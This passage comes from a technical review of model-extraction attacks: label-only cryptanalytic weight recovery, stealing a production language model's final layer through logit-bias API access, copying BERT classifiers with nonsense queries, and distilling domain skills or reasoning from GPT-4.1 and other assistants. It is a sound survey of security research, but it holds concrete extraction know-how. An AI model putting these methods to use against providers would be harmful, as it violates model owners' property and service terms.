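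*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The attack still required guessing the signs, and later literature describes its targets as having no more than four hidden neurons. A month after that paper, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that needed no exhaustive guessing and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 weights.

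That test supports the separate steps of the method but gives no query count for a real attack. The experiment assumed a perfect copy of all earlier layers when attacking each new one, and it read some slopes directly from the network instead of estimating them from labels. It also left out the time for sorting the corners by neuron, which would have taken weeks if done naively. A less important limitation is that the network classified only 52% of pictures correctly, which is normal for its simple design.

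Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) also question the polynomial-time claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They trained networks with 20 layers and found neurons that almost never switched. The rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. If a neuron switches for fewer than one input in a billion, a copier with a billion queries will probably never observe the switch. The copier can ignore a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on affects everything after it, and leaving it out spoils the recovery of the next layer. They therefore work out the combined effect of the always-on neurons from the next layer's corners. The resulting copy gives the right answers as long as those neurons stay on.

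Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), from the same group, later demonstrated what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes how they copied handwritten-digit and clothing classifiers with 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Target | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Agreement |
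|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 13,472 | 5.3 billion | 395,000 | 98.5% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 13,984 | 106 billion | 7.5 million | 99.9% |
| Clothes, 4 hidden layers | 13,472 | 5.3 billion | 395,000 | 100.0% |
| Clothes, 6 hidden layers | 13,984 | 106 billion | 7.5 million | 99.7% |

Nearly all the queries went on finding corners, with 20,000 corners found for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones. Each corner took about 265,000 queries because the copier has to measure the tilt of the boundary on both sides, in all 784 input directions, by repeated halving. Working out the signs took no further queries. The agreement figures come from random inputs, not pictures of digits or clothes, so they don't directly show how well the copies would do in ordinary use.

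At a tenth of a cent per query, the smaller attack would cost $5.3 million and the larger one $106 million. The 2019 attack, which used the full numerical output, copied a network of similar size with 150,000 queries, which would cost $150 at the same price, although that network had only one hidden layer. A student could train the attacked classifiers from public data in a few minutes, so for now these attacks matter as evidence about what labels can reveal.

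Other recent work has made individual steps faster or more reliable. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) recovers weights up to sign from labels, including in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. In that paper's experiments, the older sign test still got some signs wrong in the deep layers of a fully connected network with four hidden layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another sign test and describes a fallback for neurons whose signs remain doubtful: guess the signs and check whether the next layer can then be recovered. The number of combinations to try doubles with each doubtful neuron.

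### The last layer of a language model

None of this transfers easily to a large language model. Its input is text, which nobody can change by a thousandth, and most current models use smooth units that have no bends. Its final step, however, is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

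z = W·h

The model's hidden width, d, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more. All the scores come from the same d numbers, so they can't vary independently. The score vectors lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and returns these scores for the next word.

| Prompt | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
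| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The third row is twice the first minus the second. If every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two rows, the hidden width is 2. For a real model, the copier collects slightly more than d score vectors and counts how many are independent. Because of rounding, no vector is an exact combination of the others, but the singular values, which measure how much each dimension contributes, drop sharply after the first d.

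The same vectors almost give W itself. Put d of them side by side in a matrix Q, and put their unknown hidden states in a matrix H. Then Q = W·H, so the copier has W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. More queries can't remove this uncertainty. For any invertible matrix G,

W·h = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h)

so a model with last layer W·G and hidden states G⁻¹·h would return exactly the same scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to attack commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers could therefore obtain the scores of the whole vocabulary a few tokens at a time, which took thousands of queries for a single score vector.

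| Model | Hidden width | Queries for the last layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | under 20 million | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | under 40 million | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | found but not published | under 400 million (estimate) | under $2,000 (estimate) |

The huge numbers of queries cost very little in total because OpenAI charged by the token and the queries were very short. Each Babbage query cost about 0.00003 cents. Finding only the width cost even less because the copier needs slightly more than d scores from each vector and can skip the rest of the vocabulary.

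Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000 in queries. They also proposed uses for the subspace other than copying. For instance, it works as a signature, so customers could check which model produced a set of scores, or notice that a provider had changed the model without telling them.

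OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI stopped customers from using logit bias to reveal further log-probabilities, the technique that had made the attack so cheap. The published prices are therefore for the interface before this change.

The copier can't answer prompts with the last layer alone, because that layer only turns hidden states into scores and the copier has none of the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state. Babbage's last layer has about 103 million weights, which is about 8% of the total if Babbage was the 1.3-billion-weight model of the same width in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The attack matters because it recovered exact information about a commercial model's weights, including a width that OpenAI had kept private.

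### Query bounds for low-rank models

Some theorists have asked whether a similar structure could let someone copy all of a language model's behavior. A table can describe that behavior, with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. The table is enormous, but if every row is a linear combination of the same S rows, it has rank S, and a copier might be able to reconstruct it from a small part.

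Liu and Moitra (2024) proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that any low-rank language model can be copied by someone who can choose any opening and query the model about what follows. The copy produces texts with nearly the same probabilities as the original. The number of queries is polynomial in the rank, the text length, the vocabulary size and the required accuracy. An earlier result by Kakade and colleagues required an extra condition on the model that holds only in restricted cases.

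A hidden Markov model is the natural example of a low-rank model. It moves at random among S internal states and emits a token at each step, so the opening affects the continuation only through the probabilities of those S states. There is little reason to expect a modern language model's probabilities to be this simple.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) makes the more realistic assumption that the table, which contains log-probabilities, is only approximately low-rank. When the continuation is a single token, the equation z = W·h keeps the rank near the hidden width. The design does not guarantee a low rank for longer continuations, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty had found in earlier experiments that tables built from a range of existing models were approximately low-rank. They prove that, under this assumption, a polynomial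 number of queries is enough to learn the model, provided that each query returns scores.

Neither theorem gives a practical estimate of the number of queries needed. A polynomial number can still be enormous. With a rank of 4,000, texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, multiplying the three gives 400 billion, and a proven bound may involve much higher powers. The second result also relies on scores for sequences the copier chooses, and providers have been restricting that kind of access.

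## Copying language models built for one task

A copier who only wants a language model's skill at one task can train a substitute on its answers, as with an image classifier, without needing its weights. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, showed that the queries don't have to make sense. They copied models built on BERT, a language model which Google had released publicly. BERT learns about language by predicting missing words in a large collection of text. A company that wants a sentiment classifier, for example, adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the company's own task.

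The study targeted four models. One classified sentences as positive or negative (the SST2 dataset). Another determined whether one sentence followed from a second, contradicted it or did neither (MNLI). The third found the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD), and the fourth answered yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ).

The copier had none of the training data. Its queries were either random strings of words from a Wikipedia vocabulary or real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. When a task needed two inputs, a program made the second from the first. For MNLI, it replaced three words of the sentence with random ones. For the question tasks, it picked words from the paragraph, put a question word in front and added a question mark, producing questions such as "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The copier then fine-tuned the public BERT on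 the target's answers.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's accuracy | Random queries | Wikipedia queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% / 84.7% |

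The last two columns give the substitute's accuracy and its agreement with the target. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap, up to 100 for identical answers. Except in the last row, the copier sent one query for each example in the target's training set.

Copying worked less well on BoolQ. The substitute's score of 66.8% is little evidence of copying, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Even with 50 times as many queries, the substitute was still 3.4 points behind the target. Hiding the targets' probabilities did little to prevent copying. On the three classification tasks, substitutes trained on labels alone lost less than a point of accuracy, probably because probabilities add less information when there are only two or three classes.

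Krishna and colleagues also varied the query budget. The table below shows the accuracy of copies made with Wikipedia queries, and the last column shows the accuracy the target would have had with only a tenth of its training data.

| Task | A tenth of the queries | All of them | Ten times as many | Target trained on a tenth of its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
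| MNLI | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| SQuAD | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| BoolQ | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

About 6,700 queries, costing roughly $6, were nearly enough to copy the sentiment classifier. When the queries were random words, the same number produced a copy that scored only 75.9%. On BoolQ, the test showed no sign that a substitute trained with a tenth of the query budget had learned anything. Real examples were far more useful than made-up queries on the harder tasks. About 39,000 labelled MNLI pairs produced a better model than 3.9 million queries did.

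### Why nonsense worked

The public BERT already represents a great deal about words and grammar, so a substitute built on it only has to learn from the target's answers how to use that information for the task. Krishna and colleagues checked this with QANet, a question-answering network that starts with ready-made word vectors but no other knowledge of language. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on real SQuAD questions with the target's answers, so it could learn the task. It scored 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random ones. Replacing real data with Wikipedia queries therefore lowered QANet's score by about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT.

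The substitute and target don't have to start from the same pretrained model. A substitute built on the larger of BERT's two versions did better than one built on the smaller, whichever version the target used. For a given substitute size, matching the target's version helped a little. A substitute built on XLNet, a stronger model from another family, scored 89.2 on SQuAD with Wikipedia queries, compared with 86.1 for one built on BERT.

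The nonsense queries also had some structure. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how closely their answers matched. The average agreement score was 90.4 on real questions the models hadn't seen, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random ones. Queries on which all five targets agreed made much better training data. People who answered a sample of these queries matched the targets' answers exactly only 22% to 23% of the time. They said they had looked for phrases that shared words with the question, and a substitute could learn the same rule and use it on real questions.

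The copies followed their targets only loosely. On new queries of the kind used to train it, the substitute's agreement with the target was 59.2 for Wikipedia text and 50.5 for random words, six to nine points higher than the agreement between two independently trained targets. On real questions, the substitute's agreement was 86.6, below the 90.4 between independently trained targets, so anyone with the original training data and settings could have made a closer match without sending a query.

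A substitute can even outperform its target because of its pretraining. Keskar, McCann and colleagues, in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, sent gibberish to a target that worked in one language and used the answers to train a multilingual model. The copy did far better than the target in several other languages, so it succeeded if measured by task accuracy but failed if measured by agreement with the target.

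### Choosing which texts to send

Krishna and colleagues sent the target whatever their generators produced. In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) tried to use far fewer queries by choosing them from a public collection, relying only on the labels that the target returned. The copier trains a rough substitute on a small random batch, then repeatedly applies three filters to the remaining inputs to choose more queries.

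The first filter keeps the inputs on which the substitute is least certain, measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If the substitute gives an article a 50% chance of being about sport and a 50% chance of being about business, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.47 bits. The second filter groups the uncertain inputs by how small changes to them would affect the entropy, and takes some from each group to avoid near-duplicates. The third finds the earlier queries on which the substitute still differs most from the target, and keeps the new inputs closest to them.

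The copier queries the target only with inputs that pass all three filters. If it starts with 100 random queries, and the three filters keep 200, 100 and 50 inputs in each round, it will have made 100 + 10 × 50 = 600 queries after ten rounds.

| Target | Source of queries | Queries | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BBC news topics | Other news articles | 474 | 98.7% | 85.5% |
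| BERT, BBC news topics | Other news articles | 1,070 | 98.7% | 87.0% |
| Logistic regression, digits | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.8% | 74.0% |
| Logistic regression, digits | CIFAR-10 pictures | 959 | 90.8% | 81.1% |
| Small neural network, digits | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 94.8% | 86.8% |
| Larger neural network, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 91.8% | 56.1% |

The paper's text gives 86.83% for the fourth row, which may be a mistake because it is also the figure for the small neural network.

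The owner of the news classifier had only 1,490 training articles, so 1,070 queries is 0.72 per article. With the same number of queries, the best rival selection method reached 76.4%. The choice of inputs mattered, but the substitute still made about ten times as many mistakes as the target. On CIFAR-10 the small budget was not enough, since Marich reached 90.7% with 100,000 queries in Zhu and colleagues' later comparison.

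Marich's published agreement scores compare guesses about which examples were in the target's training data. Karmakar and Basu give no agreement figure for ordinary predictions, but the two accuracies imply that it is between 85.7% and 88.4% for the news classifier and between 47.9% and 64.3% for the CIFAR-10 network.

### Training on more than the target's words

Large language models can perform many tasks without fine-tuning, so a copier who wants one skill has to extract it from a general model. *Yes, My LoRD* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports that early attempts used the same plain training as copies of older models, in which the substitute learns to reproduce the target's responses word by word. It cites Wallace and colleagues (2020) on translation and Li and colleagues (2023) on code as examples. Model Leeching (Birch and colleagues, 2023) also uses plain training on the answers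 it extracts.

Liang and colleagues' own method, LoRD, also trains the substitute on answers it writes itself. For each prompt, the substitute writes two answers. As training on the target's response proceeds, the method checks which of the two has gained more in probability, and treats that one, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. The substitute then learns by reducing

log( P(y⁻) / P(y⁺) ) + clip( log( P(y⁻) / P(y*) ) )

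where P is the probability the substitute gives to an answer, y* is the target's response, and "clip" limits the size of the second term. The first term favors the better of the substitute's own answers, and the second keeps the target's response ahead of the worse one. If neither of the substitute's answers looks good enough, the target's response takes the place of y⁺.

The extra answers require no queries. Liang and colleagues report that a substitute with 8 billion weights came within three percentage points of a commercial target with 175 billion on translation and question answering, and roughly matched it at turning data into text. They also argue that LoRD needs fewer queries in theory, because it doesn't use queries to cover every possible response. But their formula still requires covering every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of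 ten tokens, so the formula can't tell an attacker how many queries to plan for in practice.

LoRD didn't show the same advantage in Liu and colleagues' later 1,000-query test of six copying methods. It averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for plain training, and its copy was less similar to the target (0.289 against 0.337). The test covered general tasks, so LoRD could still be better at the specific tasks its inventors tested.

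### Five hundred questions to GPT-4.1

Recent studies test how much of one professional field a small model can learn from a few hundred answers. Three of them, all from 2026, target GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is well behind the strongest models now available. Yushun Dong is an author of all three and of Liu and colleagues' comparison, so this evidence comes largely from one research group.

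Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, assumed that the copier starts with no knowledge of the field. The copier asks GPT-4.1 open questions and picks out the technical terms in its answers, such as anaphylaxis. For each term, the copier prepares questions about what it is, what kinds there are, what it does and what it belongs to. The copier then sends the question on which the substitute is least certain. If the two models' answers differ, the copier asks GPT-4.1 to explain the mistake. It also asks follow-up questions when an answer covers several topics. Later papers call this method QEDKS.

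The table shows accuracy for a substitute that started as Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. For comparison, Li, Yuan and colleagues ran Model Leeching with 500 existing exam-style questions.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | Llama before copying | Model Leeching | QEDKS | Share of gap closed by QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 75.5% | 49.0% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 49% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 80.1% | 55.3% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 79% |
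| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 64.9% | 24.7% | 44.7% | 43.1% | 46% |
| FOMC (US monetary policy) | 67.1% | 41.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 50% |
| HeadLine (financial headlines) | 88.3% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 54% |
| FPB (tone of financial phrases) | 73.0% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 41% |

Five hundred questions typically closed about half the gap between the small model and GPT-4.1. Most of the improvement came early, and the small model scored 59.5% on MedQA after 150 questions. Li, Yuan and colleagues write that this score beat both rival methods at their full budgets, but their table gives 60.5% for EvoKD, the rival that chooses questions according to the small model's weaknesses.

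The number of calls may have been higher than 500, because the published algorithm counts rounds against the budget, and a single round can include both a question and a request for a correction.

Part of the improvement may come from learning how to answer this kind of test. A second substitute, which started as Gemma-2 9B, scored 41.9% on the financial phrases before copying, 24 points below Llama. After copying, the two scored 68.5% and 68.8%. Gemma seems more likely to have learned the expected answer format than to have learned so much more about finance than Llama did from the same number of questions.

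Li, Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy, which leaves agreement almost unknown when both models make many mistakes. On MedQA, for instance, agreement could be anywhere from 37.5% to 86.5%. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) measured agreement directly while testing a defense. Without the defense, a Llama substitute trained with 500 QEDKS-style queries agreed with GPT-4.1 at the following rates.

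| Field | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | MedQA | 62.3% |
| Medicine | MedMCQA | 50.2% |
| Law | CaseHOLD | 41.5% |
| Finance | ConvFinQA | 37.8% |
| Finance | FinQA | 28.4% |

Doubling the number of queries to 1,000 raised the medical figure to 68.5%. These scores are low for a copy, and some of the agreement must have existed before the copying, because both models could already answer some of the questions correctly. The comparison doesn't include the unmodified Llama, so it's unclear how much of the agreement came from the 500 queries.

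### Letting the target choose the questions

*MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) does not use the substitute to choose questions. Each time GPT-4.1 answers a question, it also proposes others that change the subject, the aspect or the circumstances. For example, a question about appendicitis leads to one about elderly patients, and then to one about elderly patients with cognitive impairment. The copier rotates among the original topics so that no single topic uses up the query budget.

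The substitutes were three sizes of Qwen3.5, a more recent family of open models. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training on about 500 answers.

| Test | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 45.8% → 47.9% | 56.6% → 62.3% | 62.6% → 65.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 36.1% → 45.6% | 62.1% → 66.7% | 67.4% → 71.1% |
| MedXpertQA (harder medicine) | 10.8% → 14.7% | 16.7% → 17.6% | 19.6% → 20.2% |
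| CyberMetric (cybersecurity) | 79.5% → 79.7% | 83.6% → 84.6% | 83.8% → 86.7% |
| SecEval (cybersecurity) | 71.9% → 78.7% | 80.6% → 83.2% | 83.0% → 85.3% |
| CTI-Bench (cyber threats) | 60.6% → 62.4% | 65.7% → 66.6% | 65.0% → 69.0% |

MapSteal's medical answers cost $5.10, about a cent each. In the same study, a similar number cost $1.31 with QEDKS and $0.70 with EvoKD. MapSteal's requests were longer because each included a description of the current topic and the directions already proposed for it. For the 4-billion-weight model, the result on the medical tests was about one percentage point better with MapSteal than with QEDKS, for an extra $3.79.

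Copying can also make a model worse. EvoKD lowered the smallest model's average MedMCQA score from 45.8% to 40.5%, mostly because one of its three runs fell to 31.2%. Li, Zhang and Dong retrained their own substitutes three times but collected the MapSteal answers only once per field, so their margins of error don't show how much a second set of questions might change the result.

### Is a narrow field cheap to copy?

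Buying 500 answers from GPT-4.1 costs a few dollars, whereas Krishna and colleagues' estimates for copying a BERT classifier in full ran to hundreds of dollars. But the low price is evidence that copying is cheap only if those answers close most of the gap between the copy and the target, and if more answers would close the rest.

Li, Zhang and Dong's budget experiment is discouraging on the second point. The 4-billion-weight model averaged 45.2% on the three medical tests before copying. Forty answers raised that to 47.3%, and another 460 raised it to only 48.9%. More than half of the improvement came from the first 8% of the answers. In other fields, the additional answers sometimes lowered accuracy. The next table shows how the same model's accuracy changed when the number of answers rose from a few dozen to 500.

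| Field | Answers at the start | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40 | +1.59 | +0.37 to +2.82 |
| Chemistry | 48 | +0.99 | −0.55 to +2.47 |
| Cybersecurity | 40 | +0.88 | +0.27 to +1.49 |
| Biology | 42 | +0.35 | not reported |
| Business | 64 | −0.20 | −2.31 to +1.89 |
| Computer science | 46 | −0.57 | not reported |
| Law | 48 | −2.35 | −3.57 to −1.14 |

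In computer science, the first 46 answers raised accuracy by 5.57 points, and adding the remaining 454 lowered it by about a tenth of that gain. The cause of the fall in law is unknown, and nobody checked whether GPT-4.1's legal answers were correct. Training settings varied somewhat between fields, so the table is better evidence that extra answers can fail to help than that law is harder to copy than medicine.

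Liu and colleagues found something similar on general tasks when they raised the budget from 100 queries to 10,000. Accuracy fell for both QEDKS and Model Leeching, with the sharpest drop for Model Leeching after the first 1,000 queries. Plain training kept its accuracy, but its copy became less similar to the target and more repetitive. The methods train on whatever data they collect, and collecting more evidently doesn't always improve the copy.

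Much of the apparent success of copying with few queries comes from the starting model. The 4-billion-weight Qwen model scored 62.1% on MedQA before any copying. The older Llama model, with twice as many weights, reached 62.0% after QEDKS's full 500 questions to GPT-4.1. The two studies may not have run the test identically, but downloading a newer small model seems to have helped about as much as asking those 500 questions.

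A model built for a narrow task isn't necessarily easy to copy either. Krishna and colleagues' BoolQ classifier chooses between only two answers, yet it was the hardest of their classifiers to copy, and 471,350 queries were not enough to match it. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that imitating a general assistant takes a substantially larger budget than copying one skill, because the prompts have to cover many fields. That is plausible, but it means only that a narrow copy needs a smaller budget than a general one, not that it needs a small one. The 500-question studies support a more limited claim, that a few dollars can noticeably improve a small model in some fields while leaving it well short of the target.

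### Tests that didn't supply the questions

A copy could also look better than it is if the copier's questions came from the same benchmark as the test. Most of these studies avoid the simplest version of this problem. Krishna and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text or nonsense and tested on real task data, and Karmakar and Basu used different public collections for the queries and the test. QEDKS and MapSteal generate most of their questions, and the Model Leeching comparison used medical questions from MedMCQA and tested the copy on other datasets.

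Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures are less independent. They kept the test questions separate from the copier's prompts, but five of the six tests came from datasets that also supplied prompts. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. QEDKS and LoRD did best there, at 33.9% and 33.4%, compared with 31.8% for plain training, which did better than both on average. A gap of about two points on some 800 questions could easily be chance, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking depends on where the prompts came from.

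Extra answers did not reliably raise scores in chemistry or biology. Extending MapSteal's budget from 48 answers to 500 raised the largest Qwen model's average on three chemistry tests by 1.79 points. It lowered the average on two other chemistry tests by 0.77 points, though the margin of error for that drop included zero. The gain on the first three barely passed the usual threshold for significance, and Li, Zhang and Dong made many such comparisons without correcting for the number, so it may be due to chance. In biology, the extra answers raised the 4-billion-weight model's score slightly on one test but lowered it by 2.21 points on a broader set.

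All of these tests have short answers that a program can mark. Li, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their classification-style tests can't represent broader reasoning or long answers, which a doctor or financial analyst using the copy would presumably want. The three GPT-4.1 studies also test each copy only in the field it was trained on, so they don't show how closely it follows GPT-4.1 in other fields. It may follow less closely there, since the BERT copies followed their targets much less closely on unusual inputs than on real questions.

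Small changes in wording can affect whether a model answers a question correctly. In a preliminary experiment, Li, Zhang and Dong rephrased 179 medical questions that the 4-billion-weight Qwen model had answered wrongly. The model then got 129 of them right without further training. When so many errors depend on phrasing, a gain of one or two points on a single benchmark is weak evidence that a copy has learned medical knowledge from its target.

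## Teaching a student model from a general assistant's answers

A copier who wants to replace a general assistant needs a student that improves at whatever customers might ask, from tax questions to debugging. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert writes that developers commonly use a stronger model's outputs as a general source of training data or to pass on one skill, such as coding or mathematical reasoning. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

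Both uses usually rely on sequence-level distillation. The copier collects the teacher's responses and trains the student to predict them one token at a time. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

−[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where P is the probability the student gives to the next token after seeing the prompt and the teacher's text up to that point. The copier needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

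Suppose the teacher replies to an arithmetic question with "The answer is 12", each word is one token, and the student gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the four loss terms are 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 2.30. Training raises all four probabilities, but the first three words appear in thousands of other answers, while "12" is right only for this question. The student therefore gets far more practice at the phrasing than at the arithmetic. If the teacher also shows its working, the student can learn from the method as well as the final number.

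### Alpaca and Vicuna

Two projects in March 2023 made copying a general assistant look cheap. For Alpaca, Taori and colleagues at Stanford trained LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on 52,000 instructions and responses written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. These examples cost them less than $500. They asked for 20 instructions at a time, so they needed far fewer than 52,000 requests.

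Chiang and colleagues made Vicuna by training LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They didn't have to send ChatGPT any queries to get this data. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they estimated Vicuna's quality at about 90% of ChatGPT's. Results like this convinced many people in the industry that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones.

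### Learning the style of an answer

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The general data, all of it free online, consisted of about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord.

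About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than LLaMA had before imitation training, and sometimes worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help.

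The students had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. The table compares their answers, after different amounts of training, with ChatGPT's. The last column compares ChatGPT's answer with a second ChatGPT answer, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a copy can match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
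| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The student models learned ChatGPT's tone from no more than 20 million tokens. In one example, a student explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an opening paragraph and a list, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have preferred it. The students also learned to avoid toxic replies, as ChatGPT does.

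Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, and had it write 6,000 similar questions with answers. The table gives scores on that test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |
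| ChatGPT's own score | 31 | 31 |

Training on the 6,000 questions closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. Training on the general data lowered both students' scores, even though it had more than ten times as many examples.

Some of this difference may be due to format. The test counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected words exactly, so a student trained on long conversations could give the right fact in a paragraph and get no credit. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. The fall from 17 to 10 is therefore weak evidence that the student forgot any facts. Format doesn't explain as easily why the general data also failed to improve academic knowledge, which was tested with multiple-choice questions.

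Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, which uses over a thousand times more text than their imitation data, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. In their tests, starting from a larger model improved scores much more than adding data did. They conclude that a weak starting model would need a data set close to the size of the pretraining data to match ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, equivalent to two billion answers of 500 tokens each, although nobody has tested whether so many are needed.

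They acknowledge that they used only plain fine-tuning and easily collected data, so better-chosen queries or reinforcement learning might have worked better. Still, Liu and colleagues got a similar result in a more recent comparison of six copying methods, where extra answers didn't make their plainly trained student more accurate.

### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two projects greatly improved a student model's reasoning with 1,000 examples or fewer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics. Each question came with a reasoning trace and answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips.

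The table compares s1 with other student models of the same size. AIME is a math competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
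| s1, controlled thinking time | Gemini 2.0 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1's distilled model | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

With controlled thinking time, s1 came close to its teacher's 60.0% on AIME. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is a single problem, and training on the first 1,000 examples raised the score by seven problems.

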